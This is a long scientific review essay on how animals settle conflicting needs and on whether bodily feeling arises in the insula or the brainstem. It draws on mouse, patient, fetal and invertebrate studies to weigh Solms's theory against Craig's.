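Aristotle wondered whether someone equally hungry and thirsty, standing midway between food and drink, would be unable to move. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice a similar choice. They kept the mice short of both food and water and fixed each one's head in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. A particular odour meant that a reward was available, and the mouse got whichever one it licked for first. The experiment used 15 mice over 22 sessions, each with hundreds of trials.

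The mice chose the same reward, food or water, many times in a row, about 16 on average according to the fitted distribution, and then suddenly switched. Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's hunger and thirst at each moment by how much it went on to eat and drink until it was sated. Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one much better than its needs did. When the two needs were roughly equal, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time.

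Richman and colleagues also used light to switch on thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, one of the brain's water sensors, for ten seconds at a time. In two mice that were hungry but not thirsty, this sometimes made them change from food to water. The preference for water lasted at least ten seconds after the light went off.

These results support Solms's idea that one need governs behaviour at a time. They fit less easily with his account of how that need gains control, in which the brain infers what is most pressing and what can be done about it. When both needs are equal and both spouts are equally close, the formula he uses would give a mouse about a 50% chance of choosing water on every trial. He could add a term for habit, as many models of this kind do. Richman and colleagues instead model the brain's state as drifting at random, like a ball on a shaken tray with one dip for food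 and another for water. The animal's needs change the shape of the tray, and the ball tends to stay in a dip until a large enough shake moves it to the other. This model reproduces the runs and the sudden switches without the brain ranking the needs.

They also recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once. In the second before the odour, when a mouse couldn't know whether a reward was coming, about 20 per cent of the neurons already carried information about what it would choose. These neurons were spread across the frontal cortex, striatum, hypothalamus and midbrain. The hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of the information than the cortex, as Merker and Solms would expect. But the study didn't test the role of the periaqueductal grey, where Solms thinks needs are ranked, and the goal looked more like a state of much of the brain than a decision made in one place.

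On Solms's theory, a mouse partway through a series of drinks feels thirst but not hunger. A mouse can't report its feelings, but people commonly say that they are hungry, tired and sore at once. They may be switching attention rapidly between these feelings, as Solms could argue. If they aren't, winning control of behaviour isn't what makes a need felt, because needs that don't control it are felt too.

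### Hunger against pain

Hunger can also suppress pain. *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need State* (Alhadeff, Su and colleagues, 2018) compared six fed mice with six that had gone without food for 24 hours. In the formalin test, researchers injected each mouse's paw with an irritant that hurts sharply for a few minutes and then again for much longer as the tissue becomes inflamed. The hungry mice reacted as strongly as the fed mice to the sharp pain but less to the inflammatory pain.

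This makes sense, because a new injury may need an immediate response, while an animal that nurses a sore paw instead of looking for food may starve. It also resembles Solms's example of the lecturer with a full bladder. Alhadeff and colleagues traced the effect to hunger-sensitive neurons in the hypothalamus that send fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, where they release the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y. Activating these neurons blocked the response to inflammation as effectively as hunger or painkillers did.

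Pain signals can also suppress feeding. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated parabrachial neurons that carry pain signals to the hypothalamus, and the mice ate less often and were less willing to work for food. *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior* reports that neuropeptide Y reaches the parabrachial nucleus from several sources and reduces lasting pain there. So some of the ranking of needs seems to happen in the parabrachial nucleus, where one need weakens the signal of another.

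The hungry mice responded less to pain, but we don't know whether they felt less of it. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, later work from the same laboratory found that some parabrachial neurons kept firing steadily after the outward signs of pain had faded. Like a footballer who plays on with an injury, a hungry mouse that ignores its paw might not notice the pain, or might notice it and carry on anyway.

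Hunger also changes what animals find rewarding. The preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hypothalamic hunger neurons amplify the dopamine response to food and suppress the response to other rewards. Keramati and Gutkin's formula predicts this when one need is much greater than the rest. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) separates a need from the motivation to act on it. When mice expected to gain food, the activity of the hunger neurons was best explained as tracking need, while that of a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus was best explained as tracking motivation. If Solms is right, the feeling of hunger should follow whatever has been prioritized, and so be closer to the motivation signal than to the need signal. Nobody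 has yet shown which signal it follows.

### Worms, slime moulds and bacteria

Hunger can also outweigh danger in animals much simpler than mice. Dipon Ghosh, Michael Nitabach and colleagues surrounded *C. elegans* worms with a barrier of concentrated solution that could dry them out, and put the smell of food on the other side. Worms that had gone without food were more likely to cross. The researchers traced this to an interneuron that makes the worm's sensors more sensitive to the barrier. Food deprivation suppresses the interneuron's effect, so a hungry worm reacts less to the danger. Hunger acts on pain in a similar way in mice, but through a different and far more complicated circuit.

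The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. For part of its life it is a single giant cell that spreads over its food, and light harms it. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it foods of different quality, some in the light and some in the dark. It usually stayed in the dark, but it moved into the light when the food there was sufficiently better. Its ranking of two options could also change when they added a third, worse one. So even a single cell's priorities can depend on what else is available, which Solms treats as an important feature of felt needs.

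Bacteria can resolve conflicts too. In the 1970s Adler's laboratory exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent at the same time, so that moving towards one meant moving towards the other. The cells responded to whichever was present at the more effective concentration. This is easy to explain, since attractants and repellents have opposite effects on the enzyme CheA and the cell responds to the net effect.

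Other bacteria have needs that they can't meet at the same time. Cyanobacteria get energy from photosynthesis, which produces oxygen, and oxygen poisons the enzyme they need to take up nitrogen. Bechtel and Bich describe how some species divide the work between two types of cell, while others photosynthesize by day and take up nitrogen at night. The second group uses a chemical clock to time the switch.

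### Unfelt conflicts in people

Our bodies settle many conflicts without our noticing. Food and air share the throat, so breathing has to stop for about a second whenever we swallow. Networks in the lower brainstem coordinate the two, usually fitting the swallow into an out-breath. We also swallow in our sleep. If the timing goes wrong, we feel ourselves choke.

The body also has to coordinate the processes that store sugar with those that release it, since running them all at full speed would be pointless. It does this with insulin and glucagon, two hormones from the pancreas. Bechtel and Bich use cases like this to argue that living things usually have many controllers acting on the same process, with none in overall charge. They expect this because evolution adds new controls one at a time without redesigning the old ones. If they are right, a complex body can have many competing demands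 without needing one place that ranks them.

Solms can accept both examples, because he says that fixed routines regulate unprioritized needs without feeling. Choking supports his view, since it is felt just when the routine fails. But the examples show that a vital need can give way to another activity many times a day without anyone feeling it. Competition alone is therefore not enough to produce feeling, at least in humans, so feeling must depend on something about the conflicts that routines can't handle.

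### Pleasure as a common currency

Cabanac's work suggests that feeling makes unlike things comparable. He noticed that the same stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the body's state. Cool water on the hand feels good to someone overheated and bad to someone chilled, and sweet drinks become less pleasant after a large dose of sugar. He concluded that pleasure is a sign of what is useful to the body at that moment.

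Cabanac then studied how people choose when their motivations conflict. In one experiment, volunteers walked on a treadmill. He fixed either the room's temperature or the treadmill's slope, let them adjust the other, and asked how pleasant or unpleasant they found the temperature and the effort. They tended to settle near the combination with the highest total rating. In another, he paid people to sit against a wall without a chair, which is painful, and they held the position longer when the pay was higher. He argued that people can compare warmth, effort, pain and money, which have no common unit, by the pleasure or displeasure each brings.

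The experiments support the idea that people weigh different things on one scale. They are weaker evidence that the scale has to be felt, because the ratings and the choices could both come from an unfelt estimate of what is good for the body. I think the results can be reconciled with Solms's claim that needs don't add up, because overheating and fatigue can remain separate needs while the displeasure they cause adds up, at least for mild discomforts. None of the volunteers was close to the point where no amount of pleasure could make up for the damage.

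Veit thinks Cambrian animals needed a common scale of value, which is a currency of this kind. As Mikhalevich quotes him, this scale "reflects the fitness values of alternative actions", and Veit identifies negative valence with pain and positive valence with pleasure.

Simpler organisms are a problem for the step from a common currency to feeling. In *E. coli*, several kinds of receptor act on the enzyme CheA, so its activity puts sugars, amino acids, poisons and the cell's energy supply on one scale, which is quite literally a common currency. Veit could object that the bacterium's exchange rates are fixed, whereas an animal can revise what things are worth to it. But they aren't completely fixed, since Bechtel and Bich report that the bacterium changes the numbers of its different receptors in response to other bacteria. The worm's trade-off, however, may need no currency, because its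 hunger simply weakens the signal from the barrier.

A currency can also misrepresent what the body gets. Keramati and Gutkin describe thirsty animals that had learned to peck at a key for water. The animals readily moved to a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not to one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates reward from taste and other sensations in the mouth, which usually predict what the body will receive. On this view, saccharin is attractive because its taste makes the brain overestimate its value as food. The animals may have been working for a pleasant sensation, but an unfelt estimate based on the same signals would have led them to the same choices.

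### Adding uncertainty, learning and choice

Solms adds three conditions to competition between needs. The animal must be uncertain how to meet its need, learn from the results, and act voluntarily. The idea about uncertainty is more than a century old. Mikhalevich quotes George Romanes, a protégé of Darwin, who held that we recognise mind where an animal adapts in ways we couldn't have predicted from its inherited nervous machinery. Romanes's evidence of choice was that it was uncertain beforehand which alternative the animal would take.

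But this uncertainty is partly the observer's, and chance can produce it. Richman's mice switched between food and water at unpredictable moments, and a tumbling bacterium ends up facing a random direction. Solms means uncertainty in the animal's own model of itself and the world, which is more demanding. Even that is common in machines. A phone estimates its position from several unreliable signals, gives more weight to the more precise ones, and may draw a circle on the map to show how far off the estimate could be. As far as anyone knows, the phone doesn't feel this uncertainty.

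Solms and colleagues concede that the artificial agent they are building does not observe its own uncertainty. Uncertainty is a property of the agent's beliefs, and it mainly drives the agent to look for information. The agent changes its plans in response to new observations, not because it represents how uncertain it is. If the agent never registers its uncertainty as such, it is unclear what would make that uncertainty *felt*.

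They also say that their agent may plausibly feel something when it is merely pushed away from its preferred state and has to infer its condition under uncertainty, which would take only one need. This seems right about people, since someone who is only thirsty still feels thirsty. So a feeling can start without an actual conflict between needs. At most, it could still be true that only creatures able to rank several needs can feel any of them, and experiments on conflicts don't test that directly.

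Learning isn't a much better sign that regulation is felt. In one study that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Their bodies had learned to correct for the cooling in advance. The animals may have felt something, but this rise in temperature doesn't look like a voluntary act that a feeling had to guide.

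Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also do what Solms says feeling is for, which is to register that things are going badly before it is too late. They began 30 units away from the ideal state, knowing nothing about which actions were good, and could move one unit at a time in either direction. An action that increased the drive counted as a punishment, so the agents became less likely to repeat it. Of 100,000 agents followed over 1,500 trials, none strayed more than 61 units from the ideal, and on average they returned to it, using only the rise and fall of a number. This shows that learning from changes in one's own condition is possible without a feeling, though the simulated world had only one variable and two actions, so the same method might not get an animal out of a burning building.

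That leaves voluntary action, the most promising addition. Breathing is a good test because people can breathe automatically or on purpose. Talking and breathing compete for the same air, yet speakers usually breathe at the ends of phrases without noticing, though they do notice when they run out of air. This supports Solms if we count talking as voluntary and the timing of the breaths as routine. However, Banzett's paralysed volunteers felt air hunger when they could do nothing about it. Their brains may still have been searching for something to do, so Solms can say that feeling requires the capacity for voluntary action, not an available action.

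He has to define "voluntary" without mentioning feeling, though, or the claim becomes true by definition. If it means only "flexible and sensitive to results", the question remains why flexible control should be felt. Global workspace theory offers one answer, that a state becomes conscious when it wins a competition in the brain and becomes available to the whole system. The goal signals spread through the brains of Richman's mice look a little like this. But Mikhalevich points out that wide availability may explain why an animal can use information without explaining why it feels like anything, and that consciousness might be a by-product of unifying the information.

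Solms's proposal makes a prediction that researchers could test in people. They could make volunteers thirsty with a salt infusion that brings everyone's blood to the same concentration, then tell some of them exactly when they will get a drink and leave the others unsure whether or when one is coming. If thirst is felt uncertainty, the uncertain group should feel thirstier. The researchers would need to separate thirst from worry, perhaps by giving a third group the same uncertainty about something unrelated to water. A clear difference would show that uncertainty intensifies thirst, but only in people who can already feel it. If there were no difference, Solms would have to explain why removing the uncertainty did not reduce the thirst.

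## Insula or brainstem: where bodily feeling arises in the brain

Solms thinks that needs become feelings mainly in the upper brainstem, which all vertebrates have. The neuroanatomist Bud Craig placed bodily feeling at the front of the insula, near the end of the route that signals from the body take through the brain, and thought that monkeys have no equivalent of this region. Both men took feeling one's own bodily condition to be the foundation of all other experience. Such feeling could be more than 500 million years old if Solms is right, but if Craig is right, awareness like ours may be limited to great apes and a few other large-brained mammals.

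### Craig's map of the body

In *How do you feel--now*, Craig (2009) starts from the primate pathway that carries bodily signals through the thalamus to the back of the insula. He thinks the back of the insula holds a map of the body's condition, with separate places for different bodily feelings. The middle of the insula represents this map again and combines it with important sights, sounds and other signals from outside the body. The front adds the person's motives and social situation to form what Craig calls a "global emotional moment", a single picture of how the whole person feels now.

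Craig's evidence for this progression comes mostly from brain imaging. The skin-cooling experiments from the first section fit it, and experiments with painful heat gave a similar result. Activity at the back of the insula varied with the strength of the heat, while activity towards the front varied with how much people said it hurt. When people knew that a loved one was receiving a painful stimulus, the front became active but the back did not. *Building the bodily self‐awareness*, a meta-analysis of many imaging studies, found that the strongest activity during interoception was in the insula on both sides of the brain.

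Craig went further and proposed that the front of the insula produces all human awareness. This region is active when people feel love or anger, enjoy music, recognise their own face, or sense that they know a word before they can recall it. In one experiment, volunteers had to look away from a cue but sometimes looked towards it by mistake. The front of the insula was more active when they noticed the mistake than when they didn't. Craig says that no other region is active in all these cases, and that awareness is the only thing they have in common.

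But noticing a mistake, hearing a favourite song and feeling pain are also all important to the person, so the insula could be responding to importance. Craig also cites frontotemporal dementia, in which people can lose emotional awareness of themselves and others as certain large neurons at the front of the insula die. But the disease also damages the cingulate cortex, which could explain the loss instead. Craig says that his model doesn't explain how a feeling is constructed.

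### Stimulating the insula

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use these electrodes to stimulate the insula and ask what the person feels. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that only 60 of 4,160 stimulations of the cortex caused pain, and that the painful sites were concentrated in and around the back of the insula.

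In the preprint *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) describe stimulating the insula in 50 patients. They counted an effect only if it never followed sham stimulation, happened again when they restimulated the same site, and grew stronger as the current increased.

| Part of the insula | Typical effect | Sites with no reported effect |
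|---|---|---|
| Upper back | Pain or warmth, usually in one part of the body | 30% |
| Lower back | Tingling, numbness or pressure, often over a wider area | 42% |
| Middle to front | Sensations in the gut, chest or throat; sometimes anxiety | 60% |
| Frontmost part | Almost none | 87% |

These results support Craig's map at the back of the insula, though stimulation never produced a feeling of cold, the sensation his group used to find the map. They count against his account of the front, since stimulating a region that produces awareness should change what people feel. They also suggest that the front influences the back more than the back influences the front, whereas Craig's account emphasises influence from back to front. The frontmost part was most active when a rare image appeared and the person had to hold back a mouse click, which fits the idea that it responds to importance.

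Craig's supporters can reply that a short session without a task could easily miss a subtle change in mood or thought. Rachidi, Minotti and colleagues (2021) make this point in *The Insula*, and note that stimulating the front of the insula has occasionally caused feelings of ecstasy. The current may also interrupt the region's normal activity instead of imitating it.

However, stimulation is a poor guide to where a feeling arises. Stimulating areas outside the insula can also produce feelings. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites work in which fear made up 84 per cent of the emotional responses to stimulating the temporal lobe, mostly at the amygdala and hippocampus. Rachidi and colleagues point out that it is debatable whether an effect comes from the stimulated tissue or from somewhere it sends signals.

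### People without an insula

If Craig is right, someone who loses the insula on both sides should lose their feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, report that every aspect of feeling was intact in a patient whose insula the herpes simplex virus had destroyed on both sides. They suggest that basic feelings arise below the cortex, and that the cortex repeats them and connects them with decision-making and imagination.

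Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, ran detailed pain tests on another patient, known as Roger. An infection at 28 had destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala. Nearly three decades later, he put a hand into water at 0 °C on four days and rated either how strong or how unpleasant the pain was. A curtain hid the water, which was comfortably warm on other trials.

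His ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three of the cold trials and 8.7 in the fourth, but stayed near zero in warm water. He pulled his hand out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, while 29 healthy men averaged 185 seconds. An expert who watched silent recordings without knowing the water temperature saw signs of pain on his face about 36 per cent of the time in cold water and never in warm water.

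Roger was much older than most of the healthy men, so it isn't certain that his pain was unusually strong. But the tests leave little doubt that he felt pain and minded it. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the regions he lost normally help to control pain. In line with this, the only two studies that carefully tested patients' pain after a surgical cut to the anterior cingulate found that the pain had increased. Denton's thirst imaging also pointed to the anterior cingulate, but Roger's pain tests didn't show whether he still felt thirst.

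Roger still had a small piece of his left insula, but it seems unlikely to explain his pain. Earlier work had found the piece disconnected from the rest of his brain, and there are informal reports of pain in a patient with no insula left. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) found in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* that most of his self-awareness had also survived, which counts against Craig's wider claim.

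A better defence of the cortical view is that other parts of Roger's cortex had taken over. He still had the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps touch, on both sides. In 2009, Sahib Khalsa and colleagues gave him a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder, and he noticed the change much as healthy people did. When they numbed the skin of his chest, his awareness of his heartbeat was impaired, but healthy people with numbed skin could still feel theirs. Roger had apparently been relying on feeling the beat through his skin. Healthy people also have a second route, which probably involves the insula. *Disentangling interoception* reports that a patient with a stroke in the insula had trouble sensing her heartbeat, while another with a stroke in the nearby white matter did not.

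The effects of insula damage may also fade with time. In 1988, researchers described six people who no longer minded pain (pain asymbolia) after a stroke that damaged the insula on one side of the brain. They tested these patients soon after the stroke, when the brain had little time to reorganise. But the damage often extended beyond the insula, and according to Feinstein and colleagues, nobody has replicated the finding.

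Feinstein and colleagues argue that if another region can take over, the insula isn't necessary for feeling pain. They are right, but that region could be elsewhere in the cortex rather than in the brainstem. They tried to identify it by scanning Roger's brain during pain, but he moved too much for the images to be usable. His case is therefore strong evidence against Craig's view, but much weaker evidence that bodily feeling arises in the brainstem.

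### Damage and stimulation in the brainstem

In 1949, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated the core of the brainstem in cats, and the slow waves in the cortex gave way to the fast, irregular activity of an alert brain. *When does consciousness arise* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) describes the system responsible as a network of more than two dozen clusters of cells. The network sends signals to the thalamus and cortex, and damage to it can cause coma. Even severe damage to the cortex alone can leave wakefulness intact.

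A 2016 study by David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that hadn't, and looked for the place that the coma-causing lesions most consistently shared. This was a region of two cubic millimetres near the parabrachial nucleus. Ten of the 12 coma-causing lesions reached it, as did one of the other 24. Solms cites this study when he says that damage to just two cubic millimetres of brainstem tissue reliably abolishes consciousness. This overstates the finding, because two cubic millimetres is the size of the shared region, not of the injuries.

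Solms and his co-authors think the arousal network keeps an animal awake, while the periaqueductal grey makes its state feel good or bad. They cite experiments in several mammals in which extensive damage to both sides of the periaqueductal grey removed almost every behavioural sign of consciousness. More limited damage could leave an animal awake but without emotional expression, with what one research group called an "affective blank stare".

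This is what we would expect if the periaqueductal grey produced feelings. But it also controls emotional calls, defensive postures and changes in heart rate, so an animal that lost it might still feel afraid but be unable to show it. Large lesions could also damage the arousal network next to it. The few reported human cases don't resolve this, because the patients couldn't describe what they felt.

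Stimulating the human brain gives more direct evidence about feeling. Solms cites a 2008 report of a patient with no psychiatric illness who suddenly became suicidally depressed during stimulation and recovered when the current stopped. He groups this case with stimulation of the periaqueductal grey and the arousal nuclei, but according to the report's title the electrode was in the substantia nigra, a different part of the midbrain. He also points out that drugs for depression and psychosis act on serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine, which come largely from cells in the upper brainstem. However, these chemicals act throughout the forebrain, so the drugs may change feeling by acting there.

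### Whether the brainstem produces feeling or only enables it

Many neuroscientists accept that consciousness depends on the brainstem but think the cortex produces it. Brainstem damage could cause coma by depriving the cortex of something it needs, just as cutting a lamp's cable turns off the bulb.

Solms argues that consciousness in the cortex depends on consciousness in the brainstem, and that affect is the most basic form of consciousness because brainstem consciousness is affective. Neuroscientists generally accept that the cortex depends on the brainstem's activity, but they dispute whether that activity is itself conscious.

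His better argument is that the brainstem does more than raise or lower the level of experience. The patient in the 2008 report felt despair, not just a change in alertness, which shows that the midbrain can influence which feeling someone has. It doesn't show where the feeling occurs, because the midbrain could be triggering despair that arises elsewhere in the brain. Panksepp's electrode experiments have the same limitation.

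Seth also objects, in his NeuroBanter review of Solms's book, that activity in cortical networks is the best guide to recovery from coma and the vegetative state. Solms could answer that doctors judge recovery mainly by whether a patient follows commands or responds purposefully, and nobody doubts that the cortex helps with that. Raw feeling might return earlier without any outward sign, but if nobody can detect it, it can't support Solms's view either.

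### Children and animals without a cortex

If the brainstem only enables the cortex to feel, a child with no cortex should feel nothing. In **hydranencephaly**, fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, probably because their blood supply fails. The brainstem usually survives because other arteries supply it. In hydrocephalus, by contrast, fluid can squeeze the cortex into a thin layer that still works.

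In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children aged 5 to 17 who had little or no cortex. The children could tell familiar people from strangers, preferred certain music, responded to pain and could learn simple associations. Barbara Aleman and Merker later surveyed the families of children with hydranencephaly and gathered more reports of this kind. Solms takes these children's responses as evidence of feeling. Seth calls this a "leap", but warns that it would also be wrong to assume the children are unconscious.

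One objection is that the children may have working cortex, since scraps of it often survive, especially at the back of the brain. Merker replied that the children's abilities don't match what is left. The back of the cortex serves vision, but the children tend to hear better than they see. This makes it less likely that the remnants explain their behaviour, but the remnants could still contribute to feeling in some other way.

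The brainstem may also have developed differently in these children. Shewmon and colleagues suggested that it and the thalamus may have taken over functions the cortex normally performs. In that case, the children could feel pain even if an ordinary person's brainstem can't produce it alone. Their pain would still refute the claim that feeling always needs a cortex, but it would tell us less about where feeling arises in most people.

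Much of the evidence also relies on parents and carers, who know the child far better than a visiting doctor does and may recognise signs of distress or pleasure that others miss. But they may also mistake a spontaneous smile for a greeting, since newborn babies smile even in their sleep. Researchers could reduce this problem by playing recordings of a parent and a stranger in random order while someone who can't hear the voices scores the child's face, much as the expert scored Roger's. A reliable difference would show that the child recognises the parent, and smiling or calming down would suggest pleasure. It would not prove that the child feels pleasure, because rats whose forebrain has been disconnected still react differently to good and bad tastes.

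Researchers have more control over which brain tissue is missing in experimental animals. Solms describes rats that had lost their cortex soon after birth. They groom, play, swim, defend themselves and mate, and the females can raise pups, though less well than other mothers. Cats without a cortex can find their way by sight and touch and learn to use a visual cue to choose the correct arm of a maze, according to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*. These animals are much more capable than the forebrain-disconnected rats, which wouldn't feed themselves.

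Removing a rat's cortex leaves the hypothalamus, much of the thalamus and other deep parts of the forebrain in place, so the behaviour of rats without a cortex doesn't show what the brainstem can do alone. If flexible behaviour is a sign of feeling, then feeling arises somewhere below the cortex, though not necessarily in the brainstem.

### Feeling before birth

The brainstem matures before the cortex, so feeling might begin earlier in an individual if it arises in the brainstem. Sal-Sarria and colleagues review the development of the arousal network and the periaqueductal grey in the human fetus.

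| Weeks of gestation | What has developed |
|---|---|
| 7 | The first serotonin-producing neurons in the brainstem |
| 12 | Mature fibres carrying noradrenaline and related chemicals |
| 19 | Receptors in the periaqueductal grey for several chemical signals, including opioids |
| 23–28 | The fetus stops reacting to a repeated vibration, then reacts to a new stimulus |
| 24 | Bursts of electrical activity linked to growing connections between thalamus and cortex |
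| 28 | Regular alternation between active and quiet sleep |

Sal-Sarria and colleagues conclude that feeling most likely begins in the third trimester, from week 28. Sceptics often point out that the fetal cortex has very little myelin. Sal-Sarria's group replies that this is mostly irrelevant if feeling depends on the thinly insulated or bare fibres that Singer and Damasio describe. They also reject the suggestion that consciousness begins when a surge of noradrenaline wakes the baby at birth, because the fetus already responds to its surroundings before then.

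The conclusion rests on the claim that the arousal network and the periaqueductal grey are enough for feeling. Fetal behaviour doesn't independently support it, since an unfelt reflex can withdraw a limb from something harmful, and even simple animals stop responding to a repeated stimulus. Regular sleep cycles aren't evidence of waking experience either. Some physiologists have argued, mainly from studies of fetal sheep, that low oxygen and sedating substances in the womb keep the fetus asleep until birth. If they are right, a fetus could have the brain structures needed for feeling without yet feeling anything.

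The date also gives little help in deciding between the brainstem and the cortex. The thalamus connects with the cortex from about week 24, so a theory that requires these connections could also place the first feelings in the third trimester. The UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which gives the cortex a larger role, concluded in 2022 that pain is unlikely before 28 weeks. The brainstem theory might predict an earlier date, because much of the structure it requires is present by the middle of pregnancy. Sal-Sarria and colleagues say the evidence from weeks 23 to 28 isn't strong enough for a firm claim, but they leave open the possibility that feeling starts then.

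Sal-Sarria and colleagues call pain relief during invasive procedures on fetuses and newborns an "ethical imperative". Doctors can take the possibility of pain seriously without accepting the brainstem theory, but for a fetus they have to weigh that possibility against the risks of the drugs to the fetus and the mother.

### A shared account and how to test it

The insula and brainstem may both contribute to feeling. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) places the basis of feeling at every level of the nervous system, from single neurons to the cortex. This fits the anatomy, since the insula sends signals back to the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey in the brainstem. Fischer's team found that, in healthy people, activity in the small brainstem region associated with coma rises and falls with activity at the front of the insula and in part of the anterior cingulate.

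In one version of a shared account, the brainstem produces basic feelings and the insula helps to regulate them and connect them with thought. This would explain why Roger still felt pain and seemed to have trouble controlling it. In a stricter version, feeling requires signals to pass back and forth between the brainstem and some part of the cortex. Roger's case is compatible with this too, if his somatosensory cortex had taken the insula's place. Cases of children with hydranencephaly would refute the stricter version if we could be sure that the children feel something and that none of their remaining cortex works.

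Experiments on people who can describe their feelings could narrow down where bodily feeling arises. The most informative result is a feeling that survives the loss of a region, because it shows that the feeling doesn't require that region. If the feeling disappears, the damage may only have cut off something that another region needed to produce it.

Researchers could use magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the somatosensory cortex in someone like Roger while one of his hands is in cold water. If the water still hurt as much, his pain probably doesn't arise there, even if he could no longer say exactly where it hurt. If the pain stopped, it would seem more likely that another part of the cortex had taken over the insula's role, though the pulses might have disturbed other regions.

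The most informative patient for testing Solms's view would be awake and able to talk despite damage confined to the periaqueductal grey on both sides. If this person still felt thirst, pain and fear as before, Solms would be wrong about the region he considers most important. Damasio's account could still be right, because it relies more on the nuclei that map the body.

Surgeons already implant electrodes in the periaqueductal grey to treat chronic pain, and some stimulation settings cause fear, so researchers could test whether that fear arises in the insula. If stimulation caused equally intense fear in a patient who had lost the insula on both sides, the insula could not be where the fear arises. To rule out the rest of the cortex, researchers would have to stimulate someone with no working cortex, and that person couldn't tell them what it felt like.

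## Signs of felt good and bad in insects, crustaceans, molluscs and worms

Bees, crabs, octopuses and worms can't tell us whether a hot surface hurts, and they lack an insula and a periaqueductal grey, brain regions that rats share with us. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small, wormlike animal that lived more than 550 million years ago, and their brains have evolved separately from vertebrate brains since then. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on behaviour when they study these animals.

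### How a behavioural marker works

A behavioural marker is something that people do when they feel good or bad and rarely do without the feeling. If another animal does it too, that is some evidence that the animal feels something. The evidence is weaker the more often an animal without feelings would behave the same way.

Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that bees feel pain, and that a certain behaviour is four times as likely in an animal that feels pain as in one that doesn't. Seeing bees do it should raise your estimate to about 31 per cent. A second behaviour that is equally strong evidence would raise it to 64 per cent, but only if the two are independent. If a single mechanism that involves no feeling could produce both, the second adds little. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* therefore gives more weight to findings that count against different alternative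 explanations than to several measures of the same response.

Nobody knows the true ratio for any behaviour in bees, but experiments on people can help, because people can report what they noticed. Jonathan Birch has proposed a "theory-light" approach that uses such experiments. It assumes only that consciously perceiving something makes certain abilities easier, without committing to a full theory of consciousness. One candidate ability is learning that one event predicts another when there is a gap in time between them. In some experiments, people learned this only if they noticed the connection, though they could learn simpler associations without noticing. Another candidate is quickly reversing what one has learned when the rules change.

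Birch suggests looking in animals for a cluster of abilities that may depend on conscious perception, and checking whether they disappear together when a stimulus is too brief to perceive consciously. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies can learn to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time, but this is only one ability, and Birch's approach needs the whole cluster.

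Kristin Andrews treats markers of consciousness as revisable because researchers first chose them by looking at humans. Mikhalevich describes the general problem that scientists have to improve their concept of consciousness and their ways of measuring it together, as they once did with temperature. Scientists could check a thermometer against melting ice, but the only comparable reference point for consciousness is humans, who may be unusual.

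Andrews also suggests assuming that animals are conscious and asking in what ways. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, make a similar assumption about many animals. They point out that researchers who rely on human signs such as speech could miss consciousness in animals and wrongly find it in language models. Assuming consciousness may improve research on how animals differ, but it can't help date the first feelings, because it takes for granted which animals have them.

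### Putting up with shocks and heat

In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported giving hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs were less likely to leave a shell of a kind they preferred. Most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells, but when offered a new one, those that stayed were more likely than unshocked crabs to approach it and spent less time inspecting it before moving in.

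A simple reflex can't explain the crab's behaviour, because the shock affected what the crab did even after the shock had stopped. The best explanation that doesn't involve feeling is that the crab's brain assigns each shell a value, and the shock lowers the value of the shell the crab is in. The crab would need to remember that something bad happened in that shell, but what it remembers might not have been painful.

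Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) made memory part of the test in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*. They let 41 bees from eight colonies forage one at a time among two pairs of feeders, which were marked by colour. The first pair held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the second held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. After the bees had foraged with every feeder at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

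When all the feeders held equally strong sugar solution, bees made half their visits to one pair before it was heated and 30 per cent afterwards. When the unheated pair held weaker solution, bees were more willing to use the hot feeders. The statistical evidence that heat changed how bees responded to the sugar on offer was only moderately strong (p = 0.039). All the bees did the hot stage second, so experience or tiredness could also have contributed to the change.

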